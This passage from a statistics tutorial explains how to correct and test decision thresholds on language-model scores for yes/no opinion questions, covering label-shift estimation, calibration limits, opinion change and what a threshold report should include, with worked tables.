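The original scores average 0.38, which is the first estimate of the new rate. Correcting the scores for that rate lowers their average to 0.31, and the next two rounds lower it to 0.27 and 0.24. The estimate settles at 0.20, where the average of the corrected scores equals the rate used to correct them. A threshold of 0.5 on the final scores gives 26 yeses instead of 64. Raising the threshold on the original scores to 0.8 has the same effect.

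A likelihood-ratio test shows whether the change is larger than chance would produce. With s for the original score and q for the corrected one, the test statistic is

2 × the sum over all statements of ln[(s × new rate)/(q × old rate)].

The test statistic here is 29.8. If the base rate had not changed, it would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the update is justified. When Saerens and colleagues tried the test on artificial data, it detected every change in all ten runs and gave no false alarms when the rate stayed the same. They recommend correcting the scores only when the test finds a change, because an unnecessary correction can slightly reduce accuracy.

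The method also raised accuracy on three medical datasets where the base rate had fallen from 50% to 20%, from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disease and from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer. It estimated the base rate at between 18% and 25%. In the artificial data, 100 unlabelled cases gave nearly as good an estimate as 1,000. These figures are averages over repeated runs, so a single estimate from 100 statements can be much further off.

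The method needs reasonably accurate probabilities, a requirement that *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes is rarely mentioned in later work. *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment* (Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani, 2020) found in large tests on text classification that the method helped only when there were very few classes and the classifier was calibrated. Otherwise it often made the probabilities worse. Yes/no questions have only two classes, but a language model's scores may not be calibrated.

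Temperature scaling may not be enough to produce calibrated probabilities. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) shows on image data that temperature scaling can leave the average score different from the true share, which would make the method estimate a change in the base rate that hasn't happened. Including an intercept in the recalibration equation avoids this. A new model version that lowers every score would cause the same error, so the anchor set should be checked first.

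### When people change their minds

The method can't detect a change of opinion about the same statements, because the scores stay the same if the model, prompt and statements do. If a group that used to accept half of the statements now accepts 70%, the scores still average 0.50 and the estimate stays at 50%. The method can detect a change in the mix of statements, or in the mix of people if each person has a separate score. Only new human answers can show that people have changed their minds.

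It also fails when the meaning of a question or the reasons for agreeing have changed. During an epidemic, people may agree that one should report neighbours who break the rules because they want to protect the sick. Some years later, the same sentence may remind them of political informers. The next example has 100 statements on each of two topics:

| Topic | Score | Share of statements accepted before | Share accepted now |
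|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.70 | 70% | 50% |
| Public order | 0.30 | 30% | 50% |

Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 has fallen from 70% to 50%, and no other threshold does better. The base rate is 50% both times, so the base-rate formula leaves the threshold unchanged. But the formula assumes that accepted statements keep the same score distribution, and the share of them scoring 0.70 has dropped from 70% to half.

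Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, simulated several kinds of change with an open model that sorts requests by intent. A confidence gate had to reach 95% accuracy among the requests it handled without a person. The researchers compared a system they never updated with one whose threshold they refitted after every 500 requests, using the Learn-then-Test method. The table shows how many of the blocks of 500 requests after the change missed the target:

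| Change | No update | Threshold refitted for every block |
|---|---|---|
| New topics | 94% | 37% |
| Two pairs of labels swap meanings | 96% | 21% |
| Portuguese requests become English | 3% | 0% |

The swapped labels most closely resemble a change in what people mean by their answers. Refitting helped a lot, but it required 572 human labels per 1,000 requests, and 302 for new topics. It worked partly by passing more requests to people, which a system that must answer yes or no to everything can't do. The change of language did almost no harm to this model, so some visible changes don't require a new threshold.

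Researchers can check a threshold for value questions by having new respondents answer a sample of the old statements, for instance whenever a new survey wave comes out, and comparing the share of yeses in each score range with the earlier share. With 100 independent answers per range, the margin of error is about 10 points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 70% to 50% but not one from 70% to 65%. If the share has moved in the same direction at every score, a new threshold may be enough. If high scores now go with fewer yeses and low scores with more, the model needs a better prompt or new training data.

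### What to report

Others can judge or recheck a threshold only if they know how it came about. A report should include:

- **Objective:** the measure that the threshold optimises, and whether the target is one person's answer, the majority's or the group's share.
- **Wording:** the full prompt in every language, the answer options and their order, and the method of obtaining the score.
- **Model version and date:** the exact model name, the provider, the settings and the dates of all runs.
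- **Responses per group:** the numbers of people, questions and answers used for fitting and for testing, along with the number of refusals.
- **Threshold with an interval:** the range of values that results from resampling people and questions and refitting each time.
- **Results per group:** the chosen measure on the test data, both at the fitted threshold and at 0.5.

For a threshold that maximises accuracy in predicting the majority's answer, the last three items might look like this:

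| Group | Statements for fitting | Statements for testing | Threshold (95% interval) | Right at this threshold | Right at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 300 | 0.62 (0.56 to 0.68) | 237 (79%) | 219 (73%) |
| B | 60 | 40 | 0.57 (0.35 to 0.78) | 29 (73%) | 28 (70%) |

In group A, the interval excludes 0.5 and the fitted threshold gets 18 more statements right. In group B, the interval includes both 0.5 and group A's threshold, and the gain is one statement, so these data give no good reason for a separate threshold.
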